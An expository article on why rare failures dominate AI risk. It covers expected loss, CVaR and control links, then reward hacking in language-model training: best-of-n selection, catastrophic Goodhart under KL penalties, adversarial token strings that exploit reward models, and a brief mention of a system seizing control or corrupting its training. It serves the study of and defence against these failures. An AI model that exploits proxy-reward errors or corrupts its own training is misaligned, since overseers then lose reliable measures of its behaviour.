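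Suppose that in the warehouse a wrong item costs $10, and an ignored stop command costs $50 million because people give that command only when lives are in danger. The expected loss is each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

| System | Deficit, in bits | Failures per million instructions | Expected loss per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, failing once in 1,000 orders | 0.0314 | 1,000 | $0.01 |
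| B, ignoring a rare stop command | 0.0000214 | 1 | $50 |

B's deficit is about 1/1,500 of A's, but its expected loss is 5,000 times larger. Each of A's $10 mistakes adds about 31 bits to the deficit, while each of B's $50 million mistakes adds about 21. If one robot had both faults, ignored stop commands would account for 99.98% of its expected loss. In general, a failure a thousand times rarer than another contributes more to expected loss if it is more than a thousand times as harmful.

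Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes a similar point about test results. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI, but the other 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe, so an evaluator learns more from the failures than from the score. Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The analogy is limited because aircraft engineers have accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and fairly stable conditions, and alignment researchers don't. Navaie takes from aviation the principle that evidence should be stronger when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse.

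### Repeated use

A failure that is rare in one use can be likely over many. If each use fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nε).

For ε = 10⁻⁶ and a robot that handles 10,000 instructions a day, this gives:

| Independent uses | Time for one robot | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 day | 1% |
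| 100,000 | 10 days | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 days | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 300 days | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.7 years | 99.995% |

A fleet of a thousand such robots would reach a million uses in less than two and a half hours.

The tracking score doesn't change with the number of uses. Over a million independent orders, I(G;S) and H(G) are both a million times as large as for one order, so their ratio is the same. To have at most a 1% chance of any failure in a million uses, a robot would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Reaching that rate would raise A's score from 99.99979% to 99.999998%.

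### Copies that share a flaw

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when developers deploy many copies of one model. Suppose a million copies each handle one instruction today, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure and almost no chance of more than ten. But the copies might share a flaw that a single event triggers, such as a particular date or a message that reaches all of them. In that case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all million copies fail today, and otherwise none do.

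The expected loss would be the same in both cases if harm were proportional to the number of failures, but it is unlikely to stay proportional when that number is large. A warehouse with one broken robot can borrow another, but not if every robot of that model breaks down on the same morning.

Uncertainty about whether a flaw exists also makes failures come in clusters. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 uses, and that without the flaw it never fails. The average failure rate is again one in a million. Over a million uses, however, the chance of at least one failure is about 1%, and if the flaw exists, the model will fail about 100 times.

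Shared flaws also make backups less useful. If three robots each fail independently on one order in a million, at least two will fail on the same order only about three times in a trillion, so an owner who follows the majority is very safe. Three copies of C would all bring the same wrong item. Three copies of B would probably each fetch a different item when told to stop, and an owner who halted work whenever they disagreed would catch the mistake. That safeguard works only because B's mistakes are random, since the copies would agree if B always fetched item 1 when told to stop.

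### Weighting guesses by their consequences

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage, which builds consequences into a measure of information. An observer sees the system's state and then chooses an action w. A gain function, written gain(w,g), specifies how much that action is worth if the true goal is g. The best average gain before seeing the state is

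max Σ p(g) gain(w,g), with the maximum taken over w,

and the best average gain afterwards is

The quantity is Σ_s max_w Σ_g p(g,s) gain(w,g), where the outer sum is over states s, the inner sum is over goals g, and w is chosen separately for each state.

The leakage is the ratio or the difference between the two. An evaluator can use losses instead of gains and look for the action with the smallest average loss.

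If the gain is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, this is the vulnerability behind min-entropy. Shannon entropy is also a special case, as Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) explain in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*. The observer states a probability for every goal, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability stated for the true one. The observer does best by reporting their real beliefs, and the average loss is then the entropy. The tracking score is therefore the right measure for someone whose losses depend only on how surprised they are by the truth.

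The 2019 paper also proves that every vulnerability measure that is continuous and convex in the observer's probabilities corresponds to some gain function. An evaluator who adopts such a measure therefore also adopts a set of stakes, even without stating them.

To apply this to B, we can imagine a worker who hasn't heard the instruction, sees which item B fetches, and must carry out the instruction independently. Supplying a wrong item or stopping needlessly costs $10. Without seeing B, the worker's best choice is to stop every time, at an average cost of almost exactly $10. After seeing B, the worker can supply the item that B fetched or stop.

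| Harm from ignoring a stop command | Worker's best action | Average loss | Share of the $10 saved by watching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Supply B's item | $0.00001 | 99.9999% |
| $1 million | Supply B's item | $1 | 90% |
| $5 million | Supply B's item | $5 | 50% |
| $50 million | Stop | $10 | 0% |

B's ordinary tracking score is 99.99989% in every row. Once the harm exceeds about $10 million, watching B is worthless because it should not change what the worker does. B does worse than the worker because it never stops. At $50 million, its expected loss is $50 per instruction, five times the loss from a robot that never moved.

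C would still score 100%, as it does on the measures that g-leakage generalises, because a worker who knew about the swap could correct for it.

Choosing the stakes is also difficult. Alvim and colleagues observed in 2014 that it is often hard to find a gain function that is expressive enough without being too complicated. The stakes must be finite. The 2019 paper excludes gain functions that produce infinite vulnerabilities, partly because a tiny change in probability could then make an infinite difference. If an evaluator treated human extinction as an infinite loss, every system with any chance of causing it would be equally bad, and the measure couldn't show which was safer.

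### The average loss in the worst cases

Expected loss can still look reassuring if the harm is very rare or the evaluator underestimates it. Financial analysts therefore also look at the upper end of the distribution of losses. Value at risk at a level such as 99% is the smallest amount that losses stay within 99% of the time. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the remaining, worst 1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that both come from one minimisation. For a loss L and a level β,

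CVaR = min over a of { a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / (1 − β) },

and the smallest a that achieves the minimum is the value at risk. At β = 0, conditional value at risk is the ordinary average.

For simplicity, they assumed that losses vary smoothly. B's losses don't, because each instruction costs either nothing or $50 million. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) deals with such cases, and *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the result as a weighted average of the value at risk and the mean loss beyond it. The worst 1% of B's instructions includes every ignored stop command and 9,999 harmless instructions for each one. The weights are therefore 0.9999 on $0 and 0.0001 on $50 million, which gives $5,000.

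| Loss per instruction | A, failing once in 1,000 orders | B, ignoring a rare stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $0.01 | $50 |
| Value at risk, 99% | $0 | $0 |
| Value at risk, 99.99% | $10 | $0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | $1 | $5,000 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 0.01% | $10 | $500,000 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 0.0001% | $10 | $50 million |

Value at risk at 99.99% ranks B as the safer robot, while conditional value at risk ranks it as more dangerous at every level. The size of the conditional figure depends on the level. Analysts commonly use 90%, 95% and 99%, and even at 99% the figure is $5,000, which would hardly suggest a $50 million accident. The figure reflects the full harm only when the share of worst outcomes it averages is no larger than the probability of the failure.

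Value at risk also depends on the period it covers. B handles 3.65 million instructions a year, so it ignores an average of 3.65 stop commands. The 99% value at risk is zero for each instruction, but for the whole year it is nine ignored commands, or $450 million. Rockafellar and Uryasev criticise value at risk for this, because the figure for a combination of risks can exceed the sum of the separate figures. Conditional value at risk never has this problem.

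As with the tracking score, B looks perfect by both measures if the evaluator leaves the stop command off the list.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A dollar figure shows how bad an outcome is but not whether it is a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a scale. They point out that theoretical work usually measures how far a system falls short of the best possible performance, but a system can fall well short and still be useful. Some work compares systems with the worst possible performance, but only a capable and malicious system would perform that badly, whereas the usual worry about AI is that a system will pursue a goal that leaves out much of what people want and cause a disaster as a by-product.

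Their scale has two reference points, both judged by people's true preferences:

- **Baseline value, V∅,** is the expected total reward if nobody deploys the system, with later rewards counting for less.
- **Orthogonal value, V⊥,** is the expected total reward of a course of events that has nothing to do with those preferences. It is statistically independent of them and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

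A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but not far enough to count as a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore call a performance V η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

When η is 1, the system has in effect undone all the benefits of past human work and of the work people would have gone on to do.

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid in which a person wants to be near one square and avoid another. Past effort has already brought the person close to the good square, and without the AI system the person would tend to get closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later progress. A position unrelated to the person's preferences is as likely to be near the bad square as the good one, so the orthogonal value is 0. A performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

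In their other example, a designer has spent a long time creating a city in the building game Minecraft. Very short programs can fill the world with random blocks or only air, and either would destroy the city. But filling the world with giant spider-shaped buildings, which a designer with a phobia of spiders might hate most, would take a longer program. Orthogonal value is therefore disastrous but well above the worst case. This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the ideal city had the shortest description, though Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological.

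The definition gives the zero point that the expected-loss figures lacked, but performance is an average over the designer's uncertainty about the world, their own preferences and the system they will end up with. On the grid, each step's reward lies between −1 and 1, and the total can't be below −10. Suppose a system scores 8 in all but one run in a million and −10 in that run. Its performance is 7.99998, which is above the baseline and so not catastrophic to any degree. If the bad runs scored 0 instead, they would have to make up more than half of all runs before the system became 0.5-catastrophic. An evaluator interested in rare disasters could apply the same scale to each run and report how often the result falls below a chosen point.

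### An unstable machine with an unreliable link

In the warehouse example, the importance of a rare failure depends on the harm that someone assigns to it. In control theory, the study of how to keep machines and processes in a desired state, rare failures can become severe because errors grow. Sahai and Mitter proved in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that the capacity of a communication link doesn't determine whether a controller can use it to keep an unstable system under control.

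Let Z be how far a machine is from where it should be. At each time step,

Z(t+1) = λZ(t) + U(t) + W(t),

where U is the controller's correction and W is a disturbance of limited size. Since λ is greater than 1, any deviation grows by that factor at every step unless the controller corrects it. A sensor measures Z and reports to the controller over a link. The link's Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information it can provide between what the sensor sends and what the controller receives.

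Apart from some special cases, the capacity has to be at least log₂ λ bits per step, because uncertainty about Z grows by a factor of λ each step. If λ is 1.5, the minimum is 0.585 bits, so a perfect link that carries one bit per step is enough. The sensor reports only whether Z is positive, and the controller pushes by 1.5 in the opposite direction. If Z starts at zero and disturbances are at most 0.5 in size, Z stays between −2 and 2.

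Sahai and Mitter then consider a link that can carry any real number exactly but loses half of its messages at random. A real number can have unlimited digits, so the link's capacity is infinite. In the best strategy, the sensor sends Z and the controller cancels it whenever a message arrives. But during a run of lost messages, nothing corrects the machine, and earlier disturbances keep growing.

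The system is stable for a given moment m if the average of |Z|ᵐ, where Z is the deviation, stays below some fixed limit at all times. For m = 1, this is the average size of the deviation. For m = 2, it is the average square, which suits cases where harm grows with the square of the deviation, as the energy of a collision grows with the square of speed. The next table shows how a run of losses affects both averages.

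| Messages lost in a row | Probability | Growth of an old disturbance | Probability × growth | Probability × growth squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 58 | 0.056 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 3,325 | 0.0032 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 11 million | 0.00001 | 111 |

Each extra loss in a row halves the probability of the run and multiplies the deviation by 3/2. The run's contribution to the average size of the deviation is multiplied by 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4, so longer runs matter less and the average stays bounded. Its contribution to the average squared deviation is multiplied by 1/2 × 9/4 = 9/8, so longer runs matter more, even though they are rarer, and that average grows without limit. The same link is good enough if harm is proportional to the deviation, but not if harm grows with its square.

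Sahai and Mitter's alternative is anytime capacity, the highest rate at which the link can carry bits while the probability of any remaining error in bits more than d steps old is at most K × 2^(−αd), for some constant K. The value of α measures how quickly old mistakes disappear. Anytime capacity lies between zero-error capacity, which allows no errors, and Shannon capacity. If the sender can see what the receiver got, keeping moment m bounded requires an anytime capacity of at least log₂ λ at α = m log₂ λ, and slightly more than this is sufficient.

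For λ = 1.5, the average size requires an α of 0.585 and the average square requires 1.17. The chance that the link loses the last d messages is 2^(−d), so the link can't provide an α above 1. Information theorists usually prove such results by comparing mutual informations, but Sahai and Mitter could not, because mutual information is "not discriminating enough" here.

In the second part of the paper, Sahai and Mitter show that bits can also differ in importance within one machine. They consider two deviations that share a link, one growing by a factor of 2^0.34 per step and the other by 2^0.05. The controller needs about 0.39 bits per step in total. The link loses 40% of the bits sent, which leaves a capacity of 0.6. But if the link treats all bits alike, it can carry only 0.38 bits per step reliably enough to keep the third moment bounded. Giving priority to bits about the faster-growing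 deviation keeps the third moment bounded over the same link.

The problem comes from acting on the information. In another of the paper's examples, a controller with a perfect link has already stabilised the machine, and an outside observer only estimates Z over a link that loses half its messages. The observer's average squared error stays bounded because a bad estimate doesn't affect the next value of Z. When a controller makes a mistake, it changes the next value of Z, and the controller needs the next message to correct it.

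Shannon capacity is enough in some situations. One is a link with bell-curve noise and limited average power, where anytime capacity equals Shannon capacity for every α if the sender can see what was received. Another is a machine with an unknown starting position but no later disturbances, if the goal is only that Z eventually settles at zero. But if the controller can only push so hard, as with any real motor, the link must be able to carry log₂ λ bits per step without any errors, because a long enough run of losses would otherwise put the machine beyond recovery.

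### When an average is enough

For many systems, an average is a good guide. Suppose A fails independently on one order in a thousand, and a wrong item costs $10 and can be exchanged. Over a million orders, the owner should expect about 1,000 failures, give or take 32, at a cost of about $10,000, give or take $320. The average failure rate is enough to set a budget here because the harms are bounded, independent and reversible. It can mislead if any of these conditions doesn't hold.

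If one failure can cost $50 million, a small error in its estimated frequency matters more than all the wrong items combined. If failures share a cause, so that all million orders go wrong one time in a thousand, the average is unchanged but the bill is either nothing or $10 million. If the first failure closes the warehouse permanently, A has a 37% chance of getting through its first 1,000 orders, and after a failure there are no later orders to make up for the loss.

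In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses similar conditions to define an easier version of the alignment problem. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that no small group of decisions can do serious harm, and that the system cannot seize control or corrupt its training before people can correct it. If conditions change, the system may behave badly until it is retrained, but this does little harm.

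Christiano's formal target limits a system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to a constant multiple of ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, and k is the number of decisions made before retraining can take effect. If ρ is $10, k is 1,000 and T is 10 billion, the allowed shortfall averages about 10 cents per decision, ignoring the constant factor. If ρ is $50 million, it averages $500,000 per decision, which is no protection. The standard mathematical guarantee also covers only simple, convex training problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but doesn't prove it.

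Even then, low stakes for each decision don't guarantee safety overall. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people didn't understand the steps well enough to know which ones to reverse.

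## How optimisation and adversaries make rare failures common

The failure rates so far assume that situations arise by chance. But someone who wants system A to fail can choose the context, and a system that searches for high scores can choose the outcome. Either can make a one-in-a-million failure routine without changing the tracking score that an evaluator measured beforehand.

### Changing the mix of contexts

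Let p(x) be how often context x occurs during evaluation and q(x) how often it occurs in use. If fail(x) is 1 when the system fails in context x and 0 otherwise, the failure rate in use is

Σ q(x) fail(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × fail(x).

How much A's failure rate can rise between evaluation and use therefore depends on how large the ratio q(x)/p(x) can get. If no context is more than twice as common in use as in evaluation, the failure rate can at most double, from one in a million to two in a million. If some contexts can become a million times as common, every order can fail.

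An adversary can produce a ratio that large. Suppose A fails whenever light hits its camera at certain angles, which happens by chance once in a million orders. A competitor with a copy of A's software could try random lighting conditions in a simulation. At 1,000 tries a second, finding one that makes A fail would take about 17 minutes on average. The competitor could then recreate it in the real warehouse with a lamp.

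If the competitor did this for every order, A would always fail. If they did it for one order in a hundred, A would fail about 1% of the time, and an evaluator who recalculated the tracking score for the new mix would get 98.6%, which still sounds good.

When p(x) is zero, the ratio is unbounded, and the evaluation provides no information about that context. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the same point about rewards in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. A reward formula checked only against an existing system's behaviour can be wrong by any amount in situations that system never reaches.

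### One exception among a million outcomes

Optimisation can produce large ratios without an adversary. Suppose a planning program chooses among 1,048,576 layouts for the warehouse, with true rewards from 1 for the worst to 1,048,576 for the best. The worst layout blocks the fire exits. The program optimises a proxy for the true reward. This proxy has no term for fire exits and gives the worst layout 1,048,577, but it gives every other layout its true reward.

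For a layout picked at random, the proxy reward identifies the layout and therefore its true reward, so the mutual information between the two rewards is 20 bits out of a possible 20. If the proxy instead gave the worst layout the same reward as the best one, the mutual information would fall by only 0.0000019 bits. Other common checks also give almost perfect results. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.999994, and the proxy puts only one in every 524,288 pairs of layouts in the wrong order.

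The layout with the highest proxy reward blocks the fire exits, so a program that picks the highest-scoring layout will block them every time, even though a program that picked layouts at random would block them only about once in a million runs.

Correlation has one advantage over mutual information here, because it depends on the size of the error. If the worst layout's true reward were minus one billion, the correlation would fall to 0.29, while the mutual information would stay at 20 bits. But an evaluator estimating the correlation from a sample would notice the drop only if the sample included that layout.

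Many training methods optimise less abruptly. They multiply the probability of each output by exp(reward/λ), then rescale the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 1, while all other outputs have a proxy reward of 0.

| λ | Probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
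| 0.05 | 99.8% |

Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the harmful output from unusual to almost certain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this by splitting a reward into a part that reflects what people find acceptable and a spurious part. The exponential applies to both, so training amplifies the spurious part too. The paper gives an example in which the reward appears predictive during training, but optimising it makes acceptable outputs less common.

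### Picking the best of n

Developers of language models often use a simpler method of optimisation called best-of-n selection. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a program called a reward model predicts how highly people would rate each one, and the user gets the response with the highest predicted rating.

Suppose a fraction δ of responses contain an error that the reward model scores above everything else. The user gets one of these whenever at least one appears among the n samples. As with failures in repeated use, the probability is

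1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ.

| Responses sampled | Bad response chosen, if δ is 1 in 10,000 | Bad response chosen, if δ is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

A robot that fails once in 10,000 orders fills the other 9,999 correctly, but best-of-n selection discards the 9,999 good responses and delivers the bad one. It can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, so the ratio rule gives the limit nδ.

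Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the effect for any pattern of errors. Let u be a response's position when responses are ranked by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let T(u) be the average true reward at that position. The average true reward of the selected response is then

∫ T(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the top of the ranking as n grows. When n is 64, about half of the selected responses, which are the ones users receive, come from the top 1% of scores. An evaluator who averages over all responses gives that 1% very little weight.

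The formula also limits what a test can show. If two reward models differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of scores, their average true rewards under best-of-n can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the range of true rewards. A test with n = 100 can therefore barely detect a defect in the top millionth of scores, which could change the average by at most 0.01% of the range. Gui and colleagues advise developers never to assume that a curve still rising at the largest n tested will keep rising beyond it.

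### Heavy and light tails

Most reward models have many errors of different sizes. A simple way to represent them is to treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus a random error. The effect of strong optimisation then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx). Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

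Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The next table compares two kinds of error, both independent of the true reward. One follows the same bell curve, and the other exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Proxy reward | Average true reward, bell-curve error | Average true reward, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

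With bell-curve errors, a proxy reward of 10 most likely combines a true reward of about 5 with an error of about 5, because either one reaching 10 alone would be far rarer. With power-law errors, an error of 10 or more has a probability of one in 1,000, while the probability of a true reward of 5 or more is only one in 3.5 million. A very high score then almost always comes from an ordinary response with a large error, and scores become weaker evidence of quality as they rise.

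El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Gui and colleagues analysed best-of-n when true rewards have an upper limit and errors are independent of them. With bell-curve errors, the average true reward climbs towards that limit as n grows. With exponential-tailed errors, it levels off below the limit. With power-law errors, it rises at first but eventually falls back to the average for a randomly picked response.

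In simulations with n up to 512, four types of error with clearly heavy tails produced a decline in every setting tried. With another type, whose tails were only slightly heavy, results kept improving, although in theory they must eventually decline. A tester who stopped at 512 would have wrongly concluded that this type of error was safe.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually try to limit optimisation. They take the reward model's score and subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model's outputs and those of the original model, or base model. The penalty is meant to keep the trained model close to behaviour that the reward model can judge accurately.

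Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit doesn't cap the proxy reward when that reward is heavy-tailed. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy for choosing outputs exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof constructs such a policy. Take all outputs with a proxy reward above some high threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t. These outputs alone then contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly

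(c/t) × log₂ [(c/t) / P(reward > t)].

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises. The next table shows this for c = 100 and a proxy reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Average proxy reward | KL divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 150 | 0.32 |
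| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 150 | 0.0045 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | about 150 | 0.000058 |

The base model's average proxy reward is 1.5, so each policy multiplies it by about a hundred. If the probability of a reward above x were e^(−x) instead, the same gain would require about 144 bits at high thresholds, and no choice of threshold would bring that figure close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base model, its average can't rise much while the KL divergence is tiny. So if the true reward is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, the policies in the table barely raise the true reward, even though the proxy reward can grow without limit. This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart.

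"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing, though it can also cause a disaster. In the middle row, one output in 10,000 is an extreme case that the base model would almost never produce. If each extreme case did $50 million of damage, the average loss across all outputs would be $5,000 per output.

Mutual information has the same weakness, since it is a KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that chooses among n candidates whose scores exceed x with probability e^(−√x). The program picks the highest score with probability 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. As n rises from a million to a trillion, the mutual information between the scores and the choice rises only from 1.07 bits to 1.22, and it approaches 1.44 bits as n grows further. The average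 score of the chosen candidate rises from 17 to 31 over the same range and grows without limit as n increases.

Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that, in that case, relaxing the KL penalty makes the average true reward arbitrarily large when the true reward has no upper limit. They found the same split for a system that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward grows without limit if the error's tails are light enough, but returns to its starting value if the error's tail is much heavier than the true reward's.

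The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would raise both the reward and the KL divergence, perhaps with real improvement. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but this can introduce another error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading program no incentive to reduce the size of its largest losses.

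### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring result can fail when a reward model's errors are not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model whose errors average zero at every level of true reward. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, those with true rewards between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. A score of 6 can come from an excellent response, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or from a mediocre response with a large positive error, which is far more common. However high the threshold, the responses that pass it have an average true reward of at most about 1.

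*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where this kind of problem begins when answers are simply right or wrong. If both groups have bell-curve scores, right answers have the higher average μ_c, and wrong answers have the wider spread σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at around

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

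Suppose right answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively. The reward model then prefers the right answer in 87% of pairs, but wrong answers catch up when n is about 3,000. With a 3-point gap, they would catch up only when n is about 66 million. The formula gives a rough scale, not the exact n at which accuracy peaks.

Gui and colleagues showed that best-of-n can do worse than random selection if the reward model's errors vary most for the worst responses. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

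*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that dependence between the true reward and the proxy's error isn't always harmful. When both follow bell curves, whether or not they are correlated, and the true reward varies more than the error, the true reward keeps rising as the proxy rises. This happens even though the correlation between true and proxy rewards among the top-scoring outputs falls to zero. A proxy can therefore carry almost no information about differences among those outputs and still lead an optimiser to good ones. In another of the paper's examples, the largest heavy-tailed errors tend to accompany the lowest true rewards, and optimising the proxy drives the true reward to its minimum.

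### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores were mostly close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

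Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the study also used a search algorithm to look for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 19 bits from the chat model and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy-tailed rewards would instead allow unlimited gains with almost no KL divergence.

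The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that errors are harmless. Kwa and colleagues note that true performance fell under strong optimisation in earlier experiments, and they attribute this to errors that depend on quality.

Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavier tails, they trained a small language model on rewards raised to powers of up to 10. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores much more extreme. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed, while the training reward mostly kept rising.

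They also trained a model to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that didn't have to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the resulting rewards had a heavier upper tail than a bell curve, and a separate reward model's scores again rose and then fell. The apparent shape of the tail of a reward model's scores therefore depends on who chooses the inputs, as A's failure rate does.

In a broader test with known right answers, Gui and colleagues compared 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were right at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one, accuracy peaked when picking the highest-scoring of two responses and was 5.9 percentage points lower when picking from 32. In three others, including one with a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, picking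 the highest-scoring response was worse from the start than picking at random, with losses of 8 to 17 percentage points.

The spread of a reward model's scores in the upper tail predicted no better than chance which combinations would benefit from a limit on n, so testing the scores alone for light tails is a poor safety check. But ordinary ranking accuracy, an average over all responses, predicted the problem about as well as a measure of the top responses did. Averages can be useful warnings when failures are common enough to appear among 32 responses, but this test did not measure whether they can warn of a defect in the top millionth.

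### Penalising large ratios

KL divergence averages the logarithm of a ratio, so it charges little for a very large ratio that applies to a rare output. Making an output a million times as common adds only about 20 bits to the logarithm. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so the same change counts as about a million:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) [q(x)/p(x)] − 1.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that developers should use it to prevent reward hacking. They define a reasonable proxy as one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under some base policy, such as typical human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when cars drive normally. But a policy trained to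 maximise average speed made self-driving cars block the ramps onto a highway, which sped up traffic on the highway and left other cars stuck.

They proved that, with gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

This bound is tight for the warehouse layouts. If the base policy picks layouts at random, a program that always blocks the fire exits raises the proxy reward by 1.73 standard deviations. The correlation is 0.999994, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million, so the penalty is 3.46. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 1.73 standard deviations, which is exactly the loss that occurs.

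The policies that exploited heavy tails also have very high chi-squared divergence, which rose from 100 million to a trillion as their KL divergence fell from 0.32 bits to 0.000058. Under the same proxy reward, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can gain at most 0.87 on average.

KL and chi-squared divergence both correspond to members of the Rényi divergences, a family indexed by order like the Rényi entropies. KL divergence is order 1, log₂(1 + χ²) is order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio is order infinity. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting the divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite for a wide class of heavy tails, though not for power laws. The next table shows how much a 1-bit limit at each order protects against A's failures.

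| Measure limited to 1 bit | Equivalent limit | Highest failure rate, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 (KL) | KL divergence of 1 bit | about 1 in 15 |
| Order 2 | Chi-squared divergence of 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Order infinity | No ratio above 2 | 1 in 500,000 |

Limiting chi-squared divergence is much safer here than limiting KL divergence, but it still allows the failure to become a thousand times as common. Only a limit on the largest probability ratio keeps a rare failure about as rare as it was.

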